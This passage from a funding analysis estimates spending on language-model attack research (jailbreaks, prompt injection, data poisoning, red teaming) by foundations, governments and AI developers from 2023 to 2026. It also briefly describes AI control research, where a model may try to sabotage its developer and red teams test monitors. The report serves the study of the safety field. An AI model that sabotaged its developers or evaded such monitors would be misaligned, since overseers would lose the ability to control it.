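Using the high share instead of the central one adds $7.5 million, about seven times the value of all the identified project grants. The high case assumes that the fellowships, events and governance team together use only a quarter of the money, which seems unlikely given how much FAR.AI plans to expand them. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial site that copies funders' records, lists two Coefficient awards to FAR.AI in 2025, $29 million for research and field-building and $6.7 million for field-building alone. If those entries are right, field-building (events and training) received at least 19% of the combined total, even without counting its share of the larger award, which also suggests the high case is unlikely.

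A staff list showing who works on which project would make the second fraction more accurate. Counting papers is easier but less reliable, because a test of a released model might take two people a few weeks while a new training method takes a team most of a year.

FAR.AI also gives grants to other researchers, using a separate $12 million from Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* lists four projects without amounts:

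- an automated red teaming framework, which the coding rule counts in full;
- a study of weaknesses such as data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) and prompt injection, which counts as half;
- work to secure models against jailbreaks, which is a defence;
- research on explaining the decisions of chess and Go programs, which doesn't count.

If the projects were the same size, 37.5% of the money would go to attack research (calculated). That share may not apply to the full $12 million, because four university projects may have used only part of that sum.

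A much lower share of Palisade Research's funding should count. It received $1,843,463 in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*, to study misuse of current models and how advances in hacking, deception and persuasion could add to the danger. Most of that work is about what models can do to others. A share of 10% gives $184,000, and even 25% gives only $461,000 (calculated), so an error in the share would barely change the total.

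The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that combines technical research with policy work and education, is closer to FAR.AI. Open Philanthropy gave it about $4 million in general support in 2023. Applying FAR.AI's three shares to that grant would give $0.4 million, $1 million or $2 million (calculated). The central figure is about a quarter of the estimate for 2023.

The decision to exclude Redwood Research could change the results more than any of these shares. Coefficient Giving says it recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Redwood pioneered *AI control*, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to sabotage its developer. Control researchers run contests in which a red team directs the untrustworthy model and a blue team tries to catch it. This resembles red teaming, but the estimate leaves Redwood out because the threat in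 control research is the model itself, while attack research is about people who get a model to break its rules. Counting a quarter of the grant would add $17.5 million over two years, almost as much as the central estimate for the whole period from 2023 to 2026.

### Grants that run for several years

Open Philanthropy gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $1.43 million in 2021 for three years of robustness research. A count of commitments made since 2023 would miss the grant entirely, but MIT spent part of it during the period. How much depends on when the work started, assuming equal spending each month (all figures calculated):

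| Start | Spent in 2023 | Spent in 2024 | Total in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | $477,000 | $0 | $477,000 |
| July 2021 | $477,000 | $238,000 | $715,000 |
| January 2022 | $477,000 | $477,000 | $953,000 |

Stanford University received $330,792 over three years for similar work, and the University of California, Santa Cruz, received $265,000, according to Good Ventures grant records. If all three grants began in January 2021, their final third adds $675,000 to 2023 (calculated). Only the high figure includes this money, because the grant descriptions mention adversarial robustness without specifying language models, and researchers in that field then worked largely on image classifiers.

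Newer grants have the opposite problem because part of their funding covers future months. In April 2024, FAR.AI received a three-year grant of $2,160,000, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*, so roughly the last five months of that funding fall after November 2026.

Funders also change the amounts they list. Open Philanthropy first listed a grant of $2.4 million to FAR.AI for alignment projects mentored by Ethan Perez. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* now lists what appears to be the same grant at $680,000, with a note that the funder updated it in September 2025. The total for Palisade rose to $2,123,463 across two grants, according to Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*. Neither change has a published explanation. An analyst who downloaded the records in 2024 would have overstated the Perez grant by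 a factor of 3.5.

### Other foundations

Schmidt Sciences publishes project titles but no amounts for individual projects. Its first AI safety programme was worth $10 million, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 27 projects that appear to belong to it, or about $370,000 each if they received equal amounts (calculated). Three of the titles are clearly about attacks:

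- One project studies why an attack that works on one model often works on others. It counts in full.
- Huan Sun's project tests and defends agents that operate a computer, so it counts as half.
- The third is about defences against prompt injection and doesn't count under the narrow boundary.

Together they give about $560,000 (calculated). The low figure counts only the first project, and the high figure counts all three in full to allow for vague titles and unequal awards. However, a project's title may not show that it involves attack research. Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* explains that Florian Tramèr, another recipient, helped build a defence that limits what an agent can do with the data it reads. Anyone testing such a system would have to attack it, but the money for that testing is not listed separately. No title in a second group of 20 Schmidt projects,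 on models that spend longer reasoning before they answer, mentions attacks.

For three smaller funders, attack research is harder to separate from other giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly supports whole organisations, including FAR.AI. The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund back projects on many subjects, although Manifund publishes its proposals in more detail. The central estimate assumes that 1% of these funders' combined AI safety giving went to attack research, the high estimate 5%, and the low estimate none. The 1% figure is a placeholder, not based on a survey, used to avoid assuming that they funded no attack research. Classifying their recipients one by one would be better.

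The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had made or was finalising about $130 million of AI safety grants by the summer of 2026. Its AI resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only the work on model safety is likely to include much attack research, so I apply the same 1% and 5% shares. If recipients spend half of the money by the end of 2026, that adds $650,000 to the central figure and $3.25 million to the high one (both calculated). The estimate could easily be too low, because the foundation is so close to a developer that deals with jailbreaks every day, or too high if a few large grants went to biosecurity.

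### What unpublished grants hide

Some publicly announced grants for attack research have no published amount. Adel Bibi and Philip Torr are studying ordinary-looking images that contain hidden instructions for AI agents, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems*. Coefficient is funding the work until June 2027. The grant would count in full under the coding rule, but the announcement does not include the amount. Much of the money will pay for access to leading models, so the project may cost considerably more than staff salaries alone.

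Other grants are missing altogether. The Long-Term Future Fund has kept some recipients anonymous, and people studying how to break a company's model might have good reasons to request anonymity. Coefficient's lists are also incomplete. These gaps probably make the count of identified grants too low, especially for 2026. The central estimate may not be too low, because it includes an allowance for missing grants, which could be too generous.

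FAR.AI's $30 million, by contrast, overstates philanthropic giving because it includes money from the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies largely finance. The fund's projects include a FAR.AI study of the gap between a model's safeguards and its attackers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That money belongs with the developers' spending, but it stays in the philanthropic estimate because FAR.AI doesn't publish how much each funder gave.

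### The estimate by year

The estimate measures spending instead of commitments. Besides the attack shares already described, it makes these assumptions:

- Recipients spend half of a grant with no stated length in the year of the award and half in the next. In its 2025 call, Coefficient expected projects to last between six months and two years.
- FAR.AI spends its $30 million evenly over three years from July 2025.
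- FAR.AI's grant programme spends $2 million a year from 2024 to 2026 in the low and central cases, and $4 million a year in the high case. The attack share is 25%, 37.5% or 75%.
- In 2023 and 2024, 5% of Coefficient's $46 million a year went to robustness, the lower share from the 2024 analysis of its grants. The central figure counts half of that as attack research, the high figure counts all of it and the low figure counts none.
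- In 2026, Coefficient awards as much for attack research as it did through the 2025 call. The high figure starts from the $5 million case and increases it in line with Coefficient's overall giving, and the low figure counts only identified grants.
- The smaller funders gave $34 million in both 2023 and 2024 and $42 million in 2025. For 2026, only the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $64 million counts, since the rest is mostly forecast.

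The central estimate breaks down as follows, in millions of dollars (all calculated):

| Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified project grants | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Allowance for other Coefficient projects | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| General support and FAR.AI's own grants | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Other foundations | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 8.4 |

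Raising FAR.AI's own attack share from 25% to 50% would increase the 2026 total from $8.4 million to $10.9 million, and lowering it to 11% would reduce the total to about $7 million. The growth from 2025 to 2026 is also uncertain, because almost half of it comes from the larger allowance for Coefficient projects, which is an assumption about grants that nobody has yet described publicly.

The final table adds the middle boundary, on the assumption that funders spend as much on defences as on attacks. The 2025 call gives this some support because it paired two areas that include attacks with two that mainly produce defences. The wide boundary adds almost nothing, because foundations rarely pay for routine product testing. All figures are calculated, rounded, and in millions of nominal dollars.

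| Year | Low | Central | High | Middle boundary, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2024 | 0.8 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| 2026 to date | 2 | 8 | 26 | 17 |

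## How much did governments spend?

Governments probably spent about $20 million on attack research in 2025 (calculated), roughly four times as much as philanthropic funders. Only about a third of this estimate comes from the budgets of institutes and programmes with a known link to attack research. The rest is an allowance for defence research, university grants and smaller institutes, and could be wrong by a wide margin.

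Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-documented spender. The British government set aside £100 million in 2023 for its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. By May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing over several years, according to The New York Times. Its budget for 2026/27 is £60 million ($80 million), about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart receives in a year. The newspaper compared that $10 million with the full £360 million, a ratio of 48 to one.

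### Which years does the £360 million cover?

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the institute until the summer of 2026. In its research plans to 2030, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026, then £60 million a year for four years. The total is £306 million, £54 million less than the reported total.

The taskforce and the institute may have spent the missing £54 million before April 2025, which would be only about half of the £100 million promised in 2023. If they had spent the full £100 million by then, the total would be £406 million, which is too high. The estimate for the period before April 2025 therefore ranges from £54 million to £100 million, with the midpoint of £77 million (calculated) as the central figure.

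In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The institute is unlikely to have spent any of this money by the end of November, so the estimate excludes it. Adding the £120 million to the £240 million planned for 2026 to 2030 gives £360 million. The match with The New York Times's figure is a coincidence, because the newspaper published it five months before the announcement.

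The £240 million is also easy to count more than once. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it in the summer of 2025, DSIT's research plans broke it down by year that October, and the department's annual report repeated it in July 2026. Anyone who added up all three could reach £720 million for the same four years.

All of these are budgets, and DSIT warns that they won't necessarily match what it spends. In the overview of its accounts for 2025/26, DSIT (2026) divides spending by public body and by broad budget line. The institute was part of the department itself and has no line of its own there. But the overview does show how far other bodies strayed from their plans:

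- The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, had a planned budget of £184 million and spent £152 million, 17% less.
- UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, had a planned budget of £8,811 million and spent £9,653 million, 10% more.

Each difference is probably due in part to costs that the accounts include but the research plans leave out. Errors of the same size would put the institute's spending for 2025/26 between £55 million and £72 million (calculated). That range is narrow compared with the uncertainty over how much of the money went to attack research.

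In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute's spending will be harder to trace after that, because it will move from DSIT's accounts to the Cabinet Office's.

The conversion from budgets to calendar years also assumes that a fifth of the early money was spent in 2023, three fifths in 2024 and a fifth in the first three months of 2025. That last fifth is £15.4 million, close to the £16.5 million a quarter that the institute had from April 2025. The central figures for the whole institute are £15 million in 2023, £46 million in 2024, £65 million in 2025 and £57 million in the first eleven months of 2026 (all calculated).

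### How much does the red team cost?

Only part of that money pays for attacks on models. The AI Security Institute lists seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Only safeguards research matches the definition of attack research, because it measures how well protections against misuse work. Control research also involves red teams, but this estimate excludes it, as the philanthropic count did.

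The cost of the safeguards team depends on how many people it has and how much each of them costs.

**People.** The low figure is four, the number of experts who were attacking a chatbot on the day The New York Times visited. The high figure is 14, from dividing 100 technical staff equally among the seven areas. The true number could be larger, but the list of areas is incomplete (the institute also works on chemical and biological weapons), and each extra area lowers the average. The central figure is the midpoint, nine.

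**Cost per person.** Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000. Doubling that to cover computing, offices and other costs, as McAleese did for company safety teams, gives a low estimate of £290,000. The high estimate divides the institute's budget of £66 million a year, minus grants to outsiders, among its technical staff. If the institute pays out its grants of more than £15 million over three years, about £61 million a year is left, or £610,000 for each of 100 technical staff. That includes the wages of policy and operations staff, whose work supports every team. The midpoint is £450,000.

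| | People | Cost per person | Yearly cost (calculated) | Share of £66 million (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | £290,000 | £1.2 million ($1.5 million) | 1.8% |
| Central | 9 | £450,000 | £4.1 million ($5.4 million) | 6.1% |
| High | 14 | £610,000 | £8.5 million ($11.4 million) | 12.9% |

The low case is hard to believe because it assumes the whole team was in one room on the day of a press visit. The high case assumes the red team uses an average share of all spending, including computing. Automated attacks cost money because they send thousands of prompts, but training models for alignment experiments probably costs more.

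A staff list would remove most of the uncertainty in this estimate, because each extra team member adds $600,000 a year if the cost per person is held at £450,000. The estimate also assumes that all of the team's work is a search for new attacks. If the team spent half its time repeating known attacks against each new model, half of the cost would count only under the wide boundary.

The estimate applies these three shares to the institute's spending in every year. This may overstate the 2023 figure, since the taskforce was still hiring then. All conversions use The New York Times' rate of about $1.33 to the pound, which slightly overstates the dollar figures for 2023 and 2024, when the pound was weaker.

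### Grants from the institute and its partners

The institute's £5 million Challenge Fund is the grant programme closest to attack research. It offered up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so it could pay for at least 25 projects. Applications opened on 5 March 2025, and DSIT (2025) planned to announce the winners within 12 weeks.

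The fund's subject was much wider than jailbreaks. It covered protection against misuse, human oversight of AI, alignment, and society's resilience to new threats. If the four subjects received equal amounts, misuse got £1.25 million. The government asked for "clear, tangible security solutions", which favours defences, so the central figure counts half of that, about £0.6 million. The high figure assumes that misuse received a third of the fund and that all of it went to attacks, which gives £1.7 million. The low figure is zero, because the whole fund could have gone to defences and other subjects. (All of these are calculated.)

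Two other lines of grants count as zero. The first, described in Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*, was announced at the Seoul summit in 2024 and was mainly about protecting society from the effects of AI. The second is the institute's funding for outside research on alignment. A few of these projects may test safeguards, but the calls were for other work.

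A separate body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, received an initial £8.22 million from central government, according to Sims in the trade magazine Security Matters. Its partners include the AI Security Institute, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the University of Oxford. AI security covers attacks on language models, but also the theft of models, attacks that fool image classifiers and hackers' use of AI as a tool. The central figure therefore includes only a tenth of the money, and the high figure a third. These fractions are judgements, and each amount is spread equally over 2025 and 2026.

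The Treasury's October package also includes £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in national infrastructure. A keyword search would probably pick up both, but this estimate excludes them because they would use AI to protect other computer systems.

### The United States

The British institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. Applying the British shares to its $10 million budget gives $0.2 million, $0.6 million or $1.3 million a year for attack research (calculated). A small centre could easily have a different mix of work, but even half of its budget would be only $5 million, about the cost of the British red team. The estimate assumes a $10 million budget in both 2024 and 2025 and nothing in 2023.

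The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is the civilian research programme most closely tied to AI safety. Its funding totalled $20 million, of which Open Philanthropy paid $5 million. The estimate includes only the $15 million of public money, because Open Philanthropy's share is a transfer.

The programme is about guaranteeing that systems that learn from data in general, including robots and vehicles, behave safely. The lower of the two shares from the 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants is 5%. If that share of the public money went to attacks on language models, it would total $750,000, or $250,000 a year from 2024 to 2026 (both calculated).

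Defence and intelligence research is probably larger. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced the GARD programme in 2019 to protect machine learning from deceptive inputs. IARPA, which does a similar job for the intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in the same year to detect hidden triggers in models. Both programmes worked at first on image classifiers, so counting their full budgets would greatly overstate spending on language model research. A later IARPA programme, BENGAL, deals with language models directly.

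The estimate doesn't price these programmes one by one. It uses a single allowance for all federal contracts and grants, including the National Science Foundation's, and sets its size by comparison with Britain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University, puts US public investment in AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. That averages $1.7 billion a year.
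2. The same survey puts Britain's public AI contracts at $454.4 million in 2024. The British red team's central cost for that year was $3.8 million, equal to 0.8% of that sum.
3. The central figure applies half of the British ratio to the American average, which gives $7.1 million a year.
4. The high figure applies the full ratio to twice the average, which gives $28 million a year.

Two differences between the countries justify halving the ratio. Britain built an institute partly for this purpose, so its ratio is probably unusual. The British sum also covers only contracts, while the American one covers both contracts and grants, which makes the ratio too high for the United States. The high case doubles the twelve-year average because federal spending on AI was probably well above it by 2024.

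This method is weak because two countries may not spend in similar proportions. The $7.1 million is a placeholder, and programme budgets from DARPA and the National Science Foundation would be a much better basis. The low figure is based only on the $250,000 from the safe-learning programme, without the comparison.

### Europe, Canada, Japan, Singapore and China

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, according to The New York Times. Their budgets surely differ, and little can be told from their names about how much of their work involves attacks. As a placeholder, the estimate uses the American centre's $10 million a year for each institute and the British shares of spending on attacks. With three institutes active in 2024, six in 2025 and seven in 2026, after Australia opened its centre, the central figures are $1.8 million, $3.7 million and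 $3.9 million (calculated). The low figure is zero in every year.

The estimate of government spending is least reliable for China. China has many universities and companies working on language models, and state money could reach attack research through any of them without passing through an institute. An error there would probably make the estimate too low.

European governments and the EU also pay for research outside such institutes. Stanford HAI puts Europe's public AI contracts at $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion from Britain. The remaining $2.1 billion averages $175 million a year. Applying the rule used for the United States gives a central estimate of $0.7 million a year and a high estimate of $2.9 million (calculated).

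The central figure for Europe is probably too low. Germany alone committed $206.6 million in 2024, more than the average for all of Europe outside Britain. The survey's European data cover contracts, but universities receive much of their public money as grants. The EU's research programmes are so large that even a small fraction of their spending would matter. Britain contributed £2,736 million to EU programmes, mostly for research, in 2025/26.

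### What budgets conceal

Budgets hide some attack research because the subject never appears in the records, and some because governments keep the work secret.

Ordinary university funding is the clearest example of the first problem. Suppose a public research council pays for a doctoral student to study machine learning for four years, and the student spends one of those years on jailbreaks. A quarter of the stipend has paid for attack research, but the council's records show only a studentship in machine learning. The supervisor's salary may come from a general grant to the university that isn't tied to any research topic.

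The British budgets that could include attack research are large. For 2025/26, DSIT (2025) allocated £640 million to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds most academic computer science, £773 million to a programme called Collective Talent, and £2,359 million to Research England, which supports universities in general. Clark (2024) put UKRI's allocations to AI research, including doctoral training, at more than £1 billion in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, but gave no separate figure for research on attacks on models.

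The estimate assumes that £1 in every £1,000 of the first two budgets pays for attack research, which gives £1.4 million, or $1.9 million, a year (calculated). This would support 28 doctoral students working full time on attacks, at about £50,000 a year each for a stipend, fees and a share of a supervisor's time. That number seems plausible for the whole of Britain. The high figure is three times as large and the low figure is zero. Leaving this money out would overstate the share of spending that comes from organisations that label their grants carefully, which are mostly foundations.

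Computing costs can also end up in the wrong budget. The AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and UKRI's budget partly funds them. If the institute used 1% of that capacity over five years, the computing would be worth £3 million a year. At the central attack share, the red team would account for about £180,000 of that (both figures calculated), too little to change the estimate.

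Secret work could change the estimate much more. In a February 2025 letter, DSIT said the institute works with the defence ministry's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and other parts of the national security community. The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Its budget includes its own staff costs whether or not it publishes the results. But when staff at a partner agency attack a model, that agency pays their wages, and outsiders can't separate those wages from the rest of its spending.

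None of the figures here attempt to include classified research, though the American allowance may cover some unclassified defence work. Even a few classified researchers would make a difference to the estimate. Ten working full-time at £290,000 each would cost £2.9 million, or $3.9 million, a year (calculated), nearly three quarters of the central figure for the British red team. American agencies have far more staff and money, so their classified spending could exceed all the British spending in the estimate.

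Governments also buy tests from red teaming companies, and the estimate counts these transfers only once, in the institutes' spending.

### The estimate by year

For 2023, the estimate halves the allowances for British universities and for American and European research, because ChatGPT was only about a month old when the year began and few public grants could have anticipated it. For 2026 it counts eleven months. The central figures are in millions of dollars, and all are calculated:

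| Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute's red team | 1.3 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Challenge Fund and Laboratory for AI Security Research | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| British university funding | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Other US federal contracts and grants | 3.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Research in the rest of Europe | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
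| Institutes in seven other countries | 0 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Total | 6.1 | 15.9 | 20.3 | 19.0 |

The growth after 2023 comes partly from the British institute's expansion and partly from assumptions about when other governments started spending. The small fall in 2026 is mostly due to the missing month. The British institute's budget also fell by 9% in April, although the Treasury's extra £120 million may reverse that.

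For the middle boundary, the estimate doubles the grants and research allowances, assuming as for philanthropy that funders spend as much on defences as on attacks. It adds nothing for the institutes' own staff, who mainly test safeguards companies built. The wide boundary would add the institutes' routine testing, but the narrow figures already include all of the red teams' work.

The high column is the sum of every high case, so the true total is unlikely to reach it unless classified work is very large. All figures are calculated, rounded, and in millions of nominal dollars.

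| Year | Low | Central | High | Middle boundary, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.3 | 6 | 22 | 11 |
| 2024 | 1 | 16 | 52 | 26 |
| 2025 | 2 | 20 | 61 | 31 |
| 2026 to date | 2 | 19 | 56 | 29 |

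## How much did AI developers spend?

AI developers probably spent about $190 million on attack research in 2025 (calculated), roughly seven times as much as governments and philanthropic funders combined. Less than $3 million of that went to outsiders as rewards, prizes and grants. The rest went to the developers' own staff and computing, and they don't publish those costs. The estimate of those costs depends heavily on one figure Anthropic released about a single week in July 2026, and other assumptions give anything from $32 million to $770 million.

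### Rewards, contests and grants

Payments to outsiders are the easiest spending to find, because developers have to advertise rewards to get people to attack their models. Most of the largest rewards are for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests.

| Developer | Reward offered | Payouts or prize money made public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak from August 2024, and up to $25,000 from May 2025 | $55,000 to the winners of a public challenge in February 2025 |
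| OpenAI | $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the biology safeguards on its ChatGPT agent, from July 2025 | $500,000 for a contest on one of its downloadable models in August 2025 |
| Google | Up to $30,000 for flaws in its AI products, from October 2025 | More than $430,000 for such flaws in the two years before that |
| Microsoft | Up to $30,000 for flaws in Copilot, its AI assistant | $10,000 for a prompt injection contest in December 2024 |

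Bounty offers are a poor guide to spending because developers pay nothing for unclaimed rewards. Some payouts also fall outside attack research. Google's programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks and pays mainly for attacks with a security consequence, such as hidden text that gets an assistant to unlock someone's front door. OpenAI's general bug bounty, which began in 2023, also excluded jailbreaks.

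The $300,000 Gray Swan contest of October 2026 was entirely about prompt injection, so the full amount counts. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, according to Kahn. If they paid equal amounts, each gave $75,000 (calculated). Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, in which vetted contestants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards. The fees for these private contests are part of Gray Swan's revenue, which the next section covers.

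The contest and the payouts in the table total about $1.3 million over four years (calculated). The central estimate adds roughly the same amount for rewards the companies never announced.

Two grant programmes were larger. OpenAI started its $10 million Superalignment grants in December 2023, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, to fund research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Resistance to attacks was only one of several topics, so the central estimate includes 10% of the money. The Frontier Model Forum's fund of more than $10 million concentrated on red teaming and evaluation, so the estimate includes a higher share, one third. Both shares are judgements. Both programmes also included money from philanthropists, and some of the Forum's money is already counted in the philanthropic estimate through FAR.AI.

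The central figures for payments to outsiders, in millions of dollars and all calculated, assume that recipients of the OpenAI grants spent the money evenly over 2024 and 2025, and that the Forum's grants ran from 2024 to 2026:

| Payment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounties and contests | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment grants | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
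| Frontier Model Forum fund | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Total | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The low estimate halves these totals and the high estimate doubles them. Errors here have little effect on the overall estimate, because even if all the money from both grant programmes had gone to attack research, it would add only about $16 million over three years.

### Six per cent of one week

The best starting point for estimating work inside the companies is a disclosure Anthropic made on 17 September 2026. Safety work took about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research that AI agents carried out themselves took about 12%.

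Anthropic published the shares alongside measurements of how much AI research its models do and how well people oversee its agents. It explained in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it wanted to give the public and governments a view of what happens inside AI companies.

The 6% is a share of research computing, so it excludes the much larger pool of chips used to answer customers' requests. It also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work, a term that usually covers alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities as well as safeguards. Attack research is a small part of that. The estimate assumes that Anthropic counted its attack research as safety work. If it counted some of that research as product engineering, the 6% excludes it.

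It would be a mistake to read the figure as Anthropic's safety budget, for several reasons:

- **The week may not be typical.** Training a large model can occupy a great many chips for weeks. The safety share falls while that happens and rises afterwards, even if the safety researchers do exactly the same work.
- **Computing has no single price.** Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, at a much higher price than it pays under its long contracts, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported. If safety researchers mostly used the cheaper chips, 6% of the computing was less than 6% of the cost.
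- **Salaries are missing.** Anthropic itself cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model, so the share doesn't show the company's whole effort, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in that quarter, or about $760 million a week. If half of that was for research, safety work used about $23 million of computing in the measured week (calculated), which is more than the central estimate of what all governments spent on attack research in 2025.

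### What the accounts show

Converting 6% into a yearly amount requires knowing what Anthropic spends on research computing. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. It added third-quarter results on 2 November.

The closest available figure is Anthropic's expense for computing and infrastructure, which was $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile from a firm that researches private companies. But this figure combines research with the cost of serving customers. Accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development expense, but that total would not isolate safety research or safeguards either.

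Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's own projections to estimate how the company's 2025 spending was split between research and serving customers. It estimated that $4.1 billion went to training models, which it treats as research computing, $2.7 billion to answering customers, and the remaining $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Epoch calls these estimates somewhat speculative because nobody outside the company could see which accounting rules the reported figures followed.

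The prospectus makes it possible to check them. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Combining those ratios with Sacra's totals and Parekh's growth rates gives the following bills (all calculated):

- $0.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025
- $1.4 billion in the second quarter
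- $2.0 billion in the third quarter
- $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026

The fourth quarter of 2025 is missing from that list. The midpoint of the quarters on either side is $2.7 billion, which would bring the bill for the whole year to $7.1 billion. Epoch's two computing figures add up to $6.8 billion. This is close enough to trust Epoch's total, but it can't confirm Epoch's split between research and customers.

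Epoch puts Anthropic's total costs for 2025 at $9.7 billion, based on a measure of losses that excludes depreciation. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the year's operating loss above $8 billion. Adding revenue of $4.6 billion gives total costs of more than $12.6 billion (calculated). Because the computing figures agree, most of the difference between the two totals must come from staff, shares given to employees, and other costs. Staff may therefore cost more than Epoch's breakdown suggests.

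The 2026 figures could still change. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard warning that a preliminary prospectus is incomplete, and the third-quarter results are unaudited.

OpenAI has not filed a prospectus, but the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing and owns part of the company. The reported figures do not list spending on safety or safeguards separately.

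### A worked example

Epoch puts Anthropic's research computing in 2025 at $4.1 billion. If 6 per cent of that went to safety work, safety work accounted for $246 million. But the 6 per cent share is from July 2026, and in 2025 Anthropic's research computing was much smaller and safety work may have taken a larger share of it.

The next step is to estimate what share of this spending went to attack research. The low estimate is 5%, the lower share from the 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants. The central estimate is 10%, close to the previous section's assumption that 9% of the British institute's technical staff worked on its red team. The high estimate is 20%, twice the central one.

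The example also includes staff costs. Anthropic said in 2026 that "hundreds of people" worked to safeguard against AI's risks, including people who enforce account rules or write policy. The example assumes 100, 200 or 300 such people in 2025 and applies the same attack shares to them. It also assumes that each costs $600,000 a year, the figure McAleese used for Anthropic in 2023. Pay has risen since then, but McAleese's figure also includes some computing, so the two errors partly cancel.

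| Anthropic, 2025 (calculated) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work's research computing | $246 million | $246 million | $246 million |
| Attack share | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Computing for attack research | $12 million | $25 million | $49 million |
| Full-time attack researchers | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Staff cost | $3 million | $12 million | $36 million |
| Total | $15 million | $37 million | $85 million |

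In the central case, each attack researcher uses about $1.2 million of computing a year, twice what the researcher costs. That seems believable for people running automated attacks at a company with its own chips. The low case is odder, with five people using almost $2.5 million each. Anthropic has said that safety research uses little computing, which suggests that attack research might use a smaller share of a developer's chips than of its staff. Halving the computing in the central case would reduce the total to $24 million (calculated).

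### Why the cost is so hard to isolate

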